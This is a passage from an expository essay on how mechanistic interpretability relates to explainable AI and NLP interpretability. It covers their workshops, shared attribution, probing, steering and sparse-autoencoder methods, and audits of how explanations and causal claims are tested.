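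The same conference had several safety workshops, including ones on AI governance, the safety and security of agents, and alignment with diverse values. But ICML scheduled the MI workshop at the same time on 10 July as the governance workshop and Trustworthy AI for Good, which was meant to bring the AI safety community together with people working on policy and social benefit.

NLP interpretability still has its own workshop, BlackboxNLP. For the ninth workshop, scheduled alongside EMNLP in Budapest in October 2026, the organisers listed MI among the topics, as they had in 2023. Their *Call for Papers* also asked for work on steering language models and announced a special track for repeating well-known interpretability results. The organisers were worried that popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues had raised the same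 problem about saliency maps in 2018, so researchers in NLP interpretability and MI now have to answer a criticism that once helped to set MI apart from XAI.

The workshop also publishes research on methods that MI made popular. The 28 full papers listed in BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 include a benchmark that scores sparse autoencoders on pairs of contrasting stories.

XAI's main dedicated meeting, the World Conference on Explainable AI, has a different audience. The call for the 2026 conference circulated by GDR IASIS, a French research network, invites computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and people from industry. The call covers both "explainability and interpretability", so an MI paper would be eligible. Khanbayov and Kurban's data can't show whether many MI authors submit there, because their five venues don't include the World Conference.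 They also don't include FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where researchers discuss what explanations should provide to the people affected by a decision.

### The same people or the same words

A shared topic list shows only which papers organisers hope to receive. The names of organisers and speakers are somewhat better evidence, and they show contact between the communities, at least among prominent researchers.

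The NeurIPS programme for 2025 lists twelve organisers of the MI workshop. They include Adebayo, known for the tests of saliency maps; Wiegreffe, who co-wrote the history of MI from the NLP side; Atticus Geiger, whose work on causal interventions came out of NLP; and Nanda and others from AI safety. Geiger and Nanda had sat on a panel together at another NeurIPS workshop a year earlier.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 had a narrower committee. In April it listed six organisers, four of whom, including Nanda, had served in 2025. Adebayo, Wiegreffe and Geiger were not listed. People leave committees for many reasons, and a smaller committee is usually less varied, but these links between communities evidently depend on a few individuals.

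Broader interpretability meetings have brought in people more firmly associated with XAI. In February 2026, the data-science institute EnCORE held a workshop where Sameer Singh, one of the creators of LIME, gave a keynote on the same day that Josh Engels of Google DeepMind argued for pragmatic interpretability. That summer, IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, held a week-long meeting called *Foundations of Interpretability*. Its organisers described a single field that ran from the expert systems of the 1980s, through models designed to be understandable, to MI. One organiser was Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher whose work is standard reading in XAI.

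Some MI and safety researchers also present their work to XAI audiences. In June 2026 Zhijing Jin, who directs the safety organisation EuroSafeAI, and Abir Harrasse presented a research programme at an XAI seminar at Imperial College London (Jin and Harrasse, 2026). The programme included circuits and software for tracing them in language models. Jin was also an organiser of Trustworthy AI for Good. She therefore linked all three communities within a few weeks, though most attendees presumably went to only one of the events.

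Less prominent researchers have also met, for example at the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability at ICML 2025. One poster session there included a study of probes for detecting deception, a typical safety concern, and another on letting people correct the concepts a model uses, which is closer to XAI. Both studies focused on practical uses. The organisers had asked for practical applications and for comparisons between interpretability methods and alternatives such as prompting.

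Even so, presence at the same conference can be weak evidence of convergence. NeurIPS 2025 had about 29,000 attendees, according to *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (Boris the Brave, 2025), by a blogger who had recently joined the research organisation Timaeus. Boris went to present a poster at the MI workshop and to "hobnob with other AI Safety researchers". It was Boris's first in-person academic conference, but the trip was largely to meet people from a community Boris already belonged to. During the MI workshop, Himabindu Lakkaraju, a prominent XAI researcher, was co-organising a separate workshop on machine learning and regulation.

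Groups with little connection to the original MI community have also adopted the label. In March 2026, ECIR's *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced MI methods to researchers who study search engines, aiming to strengthen an "interpretability and explainability community" in their field. The MeMo Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026) pairs "mechanistic interpretability" with "by-design" neuro-symbolic approaches, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A keyword search would count papers from both events as MI, even if the people who wrote them had no ties to the original community.

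Programmes and speaker lists probably make the communities look more mixed than they are, because organisers often deliberately invite speakers from different backgrounds. Lists of accepted authors would be a better test. For each edition of the MI workshop, an analyst could count how many authors had presented at BlackboxNLP or the World Conference on Explainable AI in the previous three years. The overlap with BlackboxNLP would probably be much larger, since its organisers have tried to attract MI researchers since 2023 and the two workshops accept many of the same kinds of paper. A rising overlap with the World Conference would be more surprising, and much better evidence that XAI and MI researchers are converging.

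## Which methods the communities share

Comparing the communities' techniques gives a different view of how close they are than comparing labels or conferences, because researchers can change how they label their work or where they submit it without changing what they do to a model. Much of the mathematics that MI researchers use is older than MI and reached them by several routes.

### Gradients on inputs and on activations

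Gradient×input is one of the simplest feature-attribution methods. It multiplies the value of each input by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes:

score of x = x · ∂y/∂x

In *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) prove that gradient×input is a first-order Taylor approximation. The method treats the network as a straight line with the slope it has at the current input, and uses that line to estimate how much the output would drop if the input were set to zero. They credit the method to *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced a rival method called DeepLIFT.

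Attribution patching does much the same calculation inside the network. Nanda proposed it in *Attribution Patching* as a substitute for activation patching that takes less compute, and illustrated both methods with a pair of prompts. In each prompt, John and Mary go to a store and one gives the other a bag. The model should predict the recipient's name, which is "Mary" in the first prompt and "John" in the second. The output y is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

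Activation patching shows how far y moves towards "Mary" when a researcher gives one activation in the second run its value from the first. Attribution patching estimates that movement without making the replacement:

estimated change in y = (h′ − h) · ∂y/∂h

Here h is the activation in the run the researcher wants to alter, and h′ is its value in the other run. If h′ is zero, the formula becomes gradient×input with the sign reversed. Nanda also describes a variant with no second prompt that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which is gradient×input applied to attention weights.

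The approximation takes far less computing. Activation patching needs a new run for every activation, whereas attribution patching needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for all activations at once. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, Nanda calculated that attribution patching would score every head at every position of a 100-token prompt about 30,000 times faster. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a single 1,024-token prompt.

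A small function shows what the approximation can get wrong. Let y = h₁ · h₂, and move from (2, 3) to (1, 1). The output falls from 6 to 1, so the exact change is −5. At the starting point, the gradient is 3 for h₁ and 2 for h₂, so the estimate is

(1 − 2) × 3 + (1 − 3) × 2 = −3 − 4 = −7

| Method | Score for h₁ | Score for h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Activation patching, one activation at a time | −3 | −4 | −7 |
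| Integrated gradients | −2 | −3 | −5 |
| Changing both together | – | – | −5 |

The missing +2 is the interaction between the two changes, (1 − 2) × (1 − 3). Attribution patching scores each activation correctly on its own, but the sum of the scores leaves out the interaction. Activation patching has the same problem if researchers patch one activation at a time. Integrated gradients, an XAI method from 2017, averages the gradient along the straight path between the two points. Deng and colleagues show that it splits such an interaction equally, so here each activation gets +1 and the total is correct.

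Both attribution patching and activation patching can also miss an effect completely with the same function. The output rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), but both gradients are zero at (0, 0), and changing either activation alone leaves the output at 0. Nanda had such cases in mind when arguing that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails.

Kramár and colleagues found important exceptions. One occurs when an attention weight is saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that small changes to its inputs hardly affect it. If the weight is the sigmoid of some score, for example, lowering the score from 10 to 0 cuts the weight from almost 1 to 0.5. The gradient at 10 is so small that the linear estimate of this change is about −0.0005, a thousandth of the true value. To fix this, they recompute the attention weight exactly and approximate only the rest of the network.

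The other exception is when an activation affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% would make it −9.99 and the estimated total 0.01. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the estimate for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and then averaging the absolute values of the results.

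*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) tested the approximation on the connections between components of a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were on average about twice as large. Yet across three tasks, ranking connections by these estimates was better overall at recovering the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand than a much slower method based on real patching. The estimates therefore seem good enough for deciding which connections to examine, even though they measure the effects poorly. The comparison is limited because the circuits found by hand were themselves imperfect.

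### Who had done it before

Researchers were already scoring internal units in this way by 2018. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extended attribution from inputs to hidden units with a measure called conductance. Sundararajan and Yan had helped invent integrated gradients the year before. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) then proved that conductance is the same as integrated gradients computed on a hidden layer, and noted that DeepLIFT could also score internal neurons.

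Nanda's account of related work, which Nanda calls brief and incomplete, omits conductance but names integrated gradients as a favourite method that "easily transfers to model internals". It also mentions a 2018 article that applied attribution to hidden activations. So Nanda, who introduced attribution patching to MI, acknowledged the XAI literature on attribution.

That credit soon disappeared. Syed and colleagues cite 21 works and Kramár and colleagues cite many more, but neither paper cites work on input attribution. Kramár and colleagues instead trace the formula to research on pruning, which makes networks smaller by removing their least useful parts. Although both papers lack this link to XAI, they do cite NLP interpretability research, including a 2020 study of gender bias by Jesse Vig and colleagues that was among the first to use activation patching on a language model.

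MI researchers did change the comparison. Gradient×input compares each value with zero, which may not be a meaningful baseline for the network. Attribution patching compares the prompt with a second one that differs in one chosen respect, so the score concerns a specific piece of information, such as who gave the bag. Researchers can also check the highest scores by actually patching those activations, as both Nanda and Kramár et al. recommend.

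### Directions that stand for concepts

Probes, concept activation vectors and steering vectors all link a property, such as whether a film review is positive, to a direction in a network's activation space. The methods differ in how researchers choose the direction and how they use it.

Researchers train a linear probe by adjusting a vector w and a constant b, optimizing only for correct classification, until w·h + b is positive for activations h from positive reviews and negative for the others.

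Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to let users find out whether a concept they care about affects a model's decisions. The user might supply pictures of stripes and random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the model's activations h for the two sets, exactly as a probe would, and the concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The user then calculates v·∂y/∂h, where y is the model's score for "zebra", to see whether moving the activations slightly towards "stripes" would raise that score.

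Researchers can make a common kind of steering vector without any training. For example, they average a model's activations for positive reviews, subtract the average for negative ones, and add a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's activations while it writes. If the text becomes more cheerful, the vector affects the model's behaviour.

These methods can produce different directions from the same data. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and positive reviews average 2 units higher than negative ones on the first and 1 unit higher on the second. The steering vector, computed as the difference of means, is (2, 1), which points mostly along the first coordinate. Suppose also that the noise in the two coordinates is independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. The best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance,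 so the probe's direction is (0.5, 1), which points mostly along the second coordinate.

Concept activation vectors, activation steering and attribution patching are still closely related. Adding αv, a multiple of a concept vector v, to an activation h changes the output y by about αv·∂y/∂h, which is α times the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues calculate. Attribution patching gives the same estimate when the patched activation is h′ = h + αv. The sensitivity therefore predicts, to first order, the effect of steering along v.

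Steering has a separate origin in NLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to word embeddings, where researchers found in 2013 that they could solve analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Probes also came from NLP, and the paper that prompted Belinkov's 2023 complaint about missing citations was about reading and controlling a model through such directions. Nobody seems to have counted how often steering papers cite concept activation vectors, so it is hard to say whether MI researchers borrowed from the XAI work on these vectors or arrived at similar methods through NLP.

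Steering improves on probing because it tests whether a direction has any effect on the network's behaviour, whereas a probe can find information that the network never uses. However, strong steering can produce activations that the network would never reach on its own, and its behaviour may then reveal little about how it normally works.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding is a method for describing data with a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active in any one example. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced it to neuroscience in 1996, to explain why cells in the visual system respond to edges. In its common form, one looks for a dictionary D and, for each data point h, a list of feature strengths a that minimise

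‖h − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the squared error in reconstructing h from the features. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the feature strengths, which discourages using many features. The dictionary's entries must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making the strengths tiny and the entries huge.

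A sparse autoencoder can have the same objective. In sparse coding, one finds the strengths by solving a separate optimisation problem for each data point. An SAE replaces this with an encoder, a single layer trained to produce the strengths directly:

a = max(0, Wh + b)

With only one feature, sparse coding and a one-layer encoder can agree exactly. Suppose that λ = 1 and that h extends 3 units along the feature's direction. A strength of 3 would reconstruct h perfectly with a total loss of 3, but a strength of 2.5 gives the minimum loss, 2.75 (0.25 from squared error and 2.5 from the penalty). If h extends only 0.4 units, the best strength is 0. An encoder that subtracts 0.5 and replaces negative results with zero gives both answers. As a side effect, the penalty makes strong features come out weaker than they should. When features overlap, sparse coding can adjust their strengths jointly,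 but a one-layer encoder computes each separately and may only approximate the best solution.

Barez and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as "built directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning", and the 2023 Anthropic paper that made them popular has "dictionary learning" in its title. But these ideas came from neuroscience and signal processing, so their use in SAEs is little evidence of contact with XAI. NLP researchers had also been interested in sparse representations for some time, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven NLP papers on them from 2018 to 2023.

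Mechanistic interpretability (MI) researchers found a new use for the method in language models, where they applied it to deal with neurons that have several unrelated meanings. They also worked at a much larger scale, and by mid-2024 they had trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models with billions of parameters. Kramár and colleagues mention successful SAEs in which only 10 to 20 features were active at a time for a layer of 500 neurons. Such results depend on the assumption that the network represents concepts as directions that add together, and that few concepts are present at once.

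### Old criticisms of new methods

Because the methods are related, critics have been able to reuse their objections. One is that a method can appear to find information where there is none. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues raised this objection to saliency maps by testing them on random networks. The same year, other researchers raised it about probes, after finding that many seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

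In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed a more specific test for probes, called a control task. They assigned labels to words at random and trained a probe to predict them. Since the network can't have learned these labels, any success must come from the probe memorising them. Suppose a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels. Its high score on parts of speech is then weak evidence that the network represents them. Barez and colleagues still treat this test as a basic standard for probing.

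A more serious objection is that many methods show what information is present but not whether the model uses it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, raise this objection against probes and attention maps and present MI as the response. But Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that SAEs have the same problem. In 2024, researchers called for SAE features to be tested by intervention, as others had for probes in 2018 and 2021. One of those earlier proposals, amnesic probing, removes a property from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe do acknowledge that MI papers back up their attention maps with causal tests more often than earlier work did.

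The choice of comparison causes problems in both literatures. Deng and colleagues observe that if an attribution method compares a picture with a black image, white pixels tend to get high scores and black pixels low ones, even when the object in the picture is black. In patching, the second prompt serves the same purpose as the black image. Nanda's two prompts differ only in who gives the bag, so patching between them can't reveal how the model determines that the answer should be a name. Nanda chose the prompts for that reason, but a reader who treated the highest-scoring components as the whole explanation would make much the same mistake as someone who trusted the saliency map.

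Causal tests aren't conclusive either. Kramár and colleagues note that when researchers patch a component, later components may compensate, which makes the patched component look less important than it is. Averaging over many prompts can also hide a neuron that matters a great deal for one name and not at all for the rest.

### What they do not share

Circuit analysis of large language models has no close counterpart in mainstream XAI. Attribution gives each component a score, but researchers who analyse circuits also want to know how components are connected and what each passes on. In the example with John and Mary, patching shows that important information moves from the second "John" to the end of the prompt around layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small. Nanda points out that this fits two algorithms. The model might pass on the fact that a name has appeared twice, or pass on the name itself and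 then choose a different one. More accurate scores could not have distinguished between these, so researchers needed further experiments to establish that the heads in those layers carry the fact of repetition.

This kind of work has older precedents outside XAI. Barez and colleagues compare it with 1990s research that extracted finite-state automata (simple machines that move between a fixed set of states) from small recurrent networks.

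XAI researchers have developed counterfactual explanations for people affected by decisions, an approach Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. For a rejected loan applicant, the method searches for the smallest change to the application that would lead the model to approve it. It might find that an income of £31,000 instead of £28,000 would have been enough. The search requires only the model's outputs. To be useful, the explanation must identify a change the applicant could act on.

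MI researchers also use the word "counterfactual", but they mean a second prompt that they choose in advance to isolate a mechanism. It doesn't have to be the smallest change that would alter the answer, and it doesn't have to be a change anyone could make in practice. The shared word could easily suggest more common ground than there is.

The communities also differ over models designed to be readable. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give decision trees as the standard example and contrast them with methods that explain a model after training. Most MI research takes the second approach. This difference may be shrinking. Barez and colleagues cover attempts to train networks with sparse weights or sparse attention so that their circuits are easier to follow. But these networks are readable mainly to specialists, while a bank could show a small decision tree to a customer.

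### Proposals for a single theory of attribution

XAI researchers were unifying attribution methods well before anyone proposed including MI methods. Deng and colleagues expressed seven methods as different ways of dividing the terms of a Taylor expansion, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) extended this to fourteen.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further. They argue that researchers use the same few techniques to score inputs, training examples and internal components, and that separate communities have developed them under different names. Their survey includes these parallels:

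| Technique | Inputs | Training examples | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace one thing | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Gradient×input | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model to many trials | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The methods in the last row are very similar. LIME alters parts of an input and fits a formula to the results. A datamodel does the same with parts of the training set, and COAR with parts of the network.

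Zhang and colleagues also use their table to look for missing methods. For instance, researchers have used second derivatives to study interactions between inputs, but the table has no such method for components. In the example y = h₁ · h₂, the second-order term is exactly the +2 that attribution patching leaves out, so such a method would be useful. It might also require a lot of computation, since the 1,200 attention heads of GPT-2 XL form about 719,000 pairs. Many methods for scoring inputs amount to fitting a simple function to the model's behaviour near one example, but Zhang and colleagues only hypothesise that this result extends to components.

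Zhang and colleagues discuss several objections to taking a common view of the three kinds of attribution. One is that the three have benefited from developing separately, because each has its own purposes and its own alternatives to be compared with. For example, someone scoring training examples wants to know whether the scores select better data than other selection methods do, and a comparison with saliency maps won't show that. Zhang and colleagues accept that methods are easier to compare within each field, but reply that a common view can still suggest new research. Another objection is that the categories omit some methods, including SAEs. They concede this too, but say that the categories cover most of the representative methods.

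Zhang and colleagues' reply to Saphra and Wiegreffe is less convincing. They take the history of separate communities as support for unification because it implies that the differences are partly cultural. But a common table can't by itself change which papers people read or what they want from an explanation. The table also covers only attribution, so it leaves out the parts of MI that go beyond scoring components, such as working out which of two algorithms a circuit implements.

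### Contact or reinvention

A shared formula is weak evidence of contact when the formula is obvious. A first-order Taylor expansion is the standard way to approximate a complicated function, and pruning researchers used one to estimate how important parts of a network were in 2016, the same year as the paper to which Deng and colleagues trace gradient×input. If two groups could reach the same expression at about the same time for different purposes, a third could have reached it later without help. With attribution patching, there was some contact, since Nanda acknowledged integrated gradients, but the reference lists of later papers show that little of it reached other MI researchers.

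More distinctive methods are better evidence of borrowing. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) finds circuits with a 2024 version of attribution patching. This version adds integrated gradients, under that name, to make its approximation more accurate. *RelP* (2025) combines patching with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 XAI method that uses special rules to pass credit for an output backwards through the network. These rules are too particular for anyone to have reinvented them by chance.

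Earlier theory in XAI made the combination possible. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had shown that a common form of LRP is equivalent to an ordinary gradient calculation with a different rule at each nonlinear step. One can therefore keep the factor (h′ − h) in attribution patching and use LRP's modified gradient in place of the ordinary one.

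Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that MI researchers have given up their original aim of distinguishing their field from saliency, since they now use gradient-based attribution. This is true of researchers who build circuit-finding methods, and they also have contact with NLP interpretability, as Syed and colleagues published their paper at BlackboxNLP in 2024. It is less true of how MI researchers describe their field. Sawant and Krejčí's review presents saliency maps, LIME and SHAP as earlier steps that MI has moved beyond, and its selection criteria exclude "purely surface-level explanations". The borrowing has mostly involved ways of calculating scores. There is much less sign of it in work on counterfactual explanations and readable models, where XAI researchers have thought hardest about the people who receive an explanation.

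## What explanations are for and how they are tested

Researchers who use the same method can disagree about whether its results are good, because they have different audiences in mind. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines explainability as "explanation for ordinary humans" and interpretability, in its narrower sense, as "explanation for theorists". By these definitions, XAI researchers should test their explanations on people, and MI researchers should test theirs on the model. Audits of published papers suggest that both groups often skip their respective tests.

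### What explainability papers claim to do

The audit that classed 19% of 617 explainability papers as mechanistic also recorded how those papers tested their explanations. For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) selected papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024 and from ICLR in 2024 and 2025 whose abstracts contained "explainable", "interpretable" or a related noun. They used a language model to confirm that each paper was mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what the paper claimed to do.

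The most common topic, at 31% of the papers, was concept-based explanation, which describes a model in terms of concepts that people recognise. This category includes sparse autoencoders, so it overlaps with the 19% on MI. Another 18% were about feature attribution. Although 77% of the papers proposed a new method, only 11% claimed to formally define interpretability or explainability.

More than half (56%) claimed to test faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Only 11% claimed to include a user study.

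Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). They checked little more than one answer per question, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%. The check is even weaker evidence that the model can detect rare features. If about 89% of papers have no user study, a model that always answered "no" when asked whether a paper had one would be right about 89% of the time.

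They also ran the questions on smaller samples from the 2025 ACL and CVPR conferences:

| Conference | MI | Feature attribution | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 18% | 18% | 11% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 23% | 11% | 11% |
| ICML 2023 | 8% | 24% | 11% |
| ICML 2024 | 17% | 25% | 9% |
| ICLR 2024 | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| ICLR 2025 | 30% | 15% | 11% |
| ACL 2025 | 27% | 9% | 20% |
| CVPR 2025 | 8% | 23% | 19% |

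The sample sizes for the last two rows are uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues report 108 papers for ACL and 79 for CVPR, but most of their published fractions fit samples of 56 and 26. If the smaller numbers are right, the 19% for CVPR represents five papers.

MI's share rose at all three machine-learning conferences, while the share for feature attribution fell at one and hardly changed at the other two. The overall 19% for MI is an average that counts each conference equally. ICLR 2025 seems to have supplied the most papers, and it had the highest share, so the proportion of all papers that were on MI was probably nearer 22%.

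Moshkovitz and colleagues count MI as part of XAI, but they mainly criticize methods that promise to help stakeholders. They exempt research on model internals aimed mainly at scientific understanding. The low rate of user studies is therefore partly due to papers they would not expect to include one. However, even if none of the MI papers included a user study, excluding them would raise the rate to only about 14%.

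### Testing explanations on people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The team worked with a librarian to find 18,254 XAI papers in the Scopus database. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested human testing. The team read these and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 (54%) had evaluated explanations with people, which is 0.7% of the whole collection.

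The 0.7% is best treated as a minimum, because it counts all of the other 18,001 papers as having tested nothing on people. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback". The list did not include "study", so the search could have missed a paper whose abstract described "a user study with 40 participants". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave only 7% of papers with human testing. They also cite Nauta and colleagues' review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated their methods with users. The estimates of 11% and one in five are more believable because they come from checking every paper in a sample.

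Some of the tests Suh and colleagues found were also poor. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation.

Giving people a task with a right answer is more informative. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) describes a survey in which participants tried to work out from explanations which of four goals a game-playing agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With one type of explanation, 69.3% of answers were right when the agent was trying to eat energy pills and ghosts, but 40.5% were right when it was trying to eat dots.

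Participants who saw which features the agent's network relied on consistently made the same mistake, choosing "survival" 144 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" only 59 times. Apparently, the features they expected to matter for each goal were not the ones the network used. An explanation can therefore describe a network accurately and still lead people to the wrong conclusion, and a test of faithfulness alone would not reveal this.

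### What researchers and practitioners want

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used or studied explanation methods in a recent project. They received 43 responses and excluded nine from people who had used only models that are interpretable by design. Of the remaining 34 people, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution and four (11.8%) had used MI, although the two were about equally common in the conference papers.

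The most common goals were to understand patterns in data and to increase trust (58.8% each), followed by debugging (52.9%). Of the respondents, 44.1% said they had checked the correctness of their explanations against expert knowledge, 35.3% with a quantitative measure and 11.8% with a user study. Nearly a quarter had not checked at all. Even so, 76.5% said the explanations had helped significantly or moderately.

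The survey had only 34 respondents, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. About 70% of respondents worked in academia, so the results are weak evidence about industry. But the preference for attribution is consistent with *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a review of NLP interpretability, which reports that stakeholders mostly use methods that relate a whole system's inputs to its outputs.

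Mosbach and colleagues, whose citation graph showed that interpretability papers are widely read in NLP, also asked 138 NLP researchers and practitioners in 2024 whether interpretability and analysis research was important and, if so, why. Almost all (133) said it was. The most popular reason, chosen by 90%, was to understand what models can and cannot do. Respondents also chose explainability for users (66%), making models more trustworthy (59%) and improving their capabilities (50%).

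Respondents could choose several reasons, and at least 56% must have chosen both of the first two. Many NLP researchers therefore see no need to decide between explanation for theorists and explanation for users, though they may still doubt that current research serves both. When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing, a quarter of the answers mentioned the lack of a unified, big-picture understanding. The next most common complaints were that the work was not useful in practice, did not improve models and gave no guidance on what to do. About 10% said researchers did not agree on reliable methods.

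Some respondents rejected usefulness as the standard. One wrote of interpretability research, "Without it, we're not doing science." Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit for recent progress in NLP than others did. This may be because they knew the average paper, while outsiders had mostly read the famous ones.

PhD students made up 41% of the sample, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research. The results are therefore evidence of what researchers think explanations should do for users, not of what users want.

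### Auditing causal claims

Most MI papers don't promise to help a loan applicant or a doctor, so critics tend to ask whether the evidence supports the papers' causal claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) borrows a standard from econometrics, where researchers are expected to state the assumptions behind any causal claim they make.

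A researcher can patch an attention head and measure how much the model's answer changes. To conclude that the model normally uses this head to produce the answer, the researcher must also assume, for instance, that patching did not activate a parallel pathway that is usually dormant. Lin and Liu object to papers that report the measurement as if it established the mechanism.

One coder first examined ten MI papers. None had a section setting out such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as evidence for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three partly did so. The other two were critiques of existing methods.

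Two coders independently classified 30 papers. They found none with a dedicated section on assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements.

This second audit adds less than its size suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell whether a paper had a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.26 on whether papers disclosed assumptions and 0.43 on whether papers used scores in their place. Lin and Liu say that the counts do not estimate how common the problem is.

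They do have good examples of hidden assumptions that later failed. Earlier papers treated the features found by sparse autoencoders as the model's own basic units, without stating that this was an assumption. Patrick Leask and colleagues then found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, so the features researchers find depend partly on the size of the autoencoder they choose.

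Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, audited 186 claims in 50 MI papers. They distinguish three levels of claim, which they illustrate with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

- If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer.
- If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusal under the tested conditions.
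- A claim that the model would have refused one particular prompt if its activations had been different requires stronger evidence still.

Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of claims were worded more strongly than the method could support. For example, a paper might say that a model "encodes" a property when a probe had shown only that the property could be decoded. When they excluded cases that depended only on conventional wording, such as "the circuit", the figure fell to 47%. Language models classified the claims, with only moderate agreement among them, and humans checked the details of 43 claims against the original papers.

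Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that MI findings are unreliable, since many authors use "encodes" loosely. The warning is fair, because the audit measured wording and did not repeat any experiments. But the wording matters if a regulator or safety team relies on it. Mismatches averaged 64% of claims in papers on circuit discovery, the highest rate, and 35% in applied work, the lowest.

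### The case for mechanistic explanation in XAI

If MI has trouble supporting its causal claims, XAI researchers might reasonably hesitate to adopt its methods. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that they should adopt them anyway, for the sake of safety.

Kästner and Crook criticize XAI for following a "divide-and-conquer strategy", in which researchers develop many methods, identify the situations in which people need explanations, and match the methods to the situations. They accept that this works for narrow questions. LIME can help people judge which of two classifiers is better, and a counterfactual explanation can show an applicant what to change. But neither reveals how the whole system works or how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation, and collecting more such explanations would not reveal this either.

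Developers can't test every possible input, so safety depends on how a system behaves in unfamiliar situations. Kästner and Crook conclude that testing must be combined with knowledge of how the system's parts work together. They recommend methods from the life sciences, such as breaking a function into smaller ones, finding the parts responsible and rebuilding the mechanism to check the explanation, as Olah's team did with curve detectors.

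Kästner and Crook's best example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers could make it classify an apple as a phone by sticking the label "phone" on the apple. An attribution method could show that the label had influenced the answer, but not why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to images of a thing and to its written name. This let them predict that written labels would fool the model in other images. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

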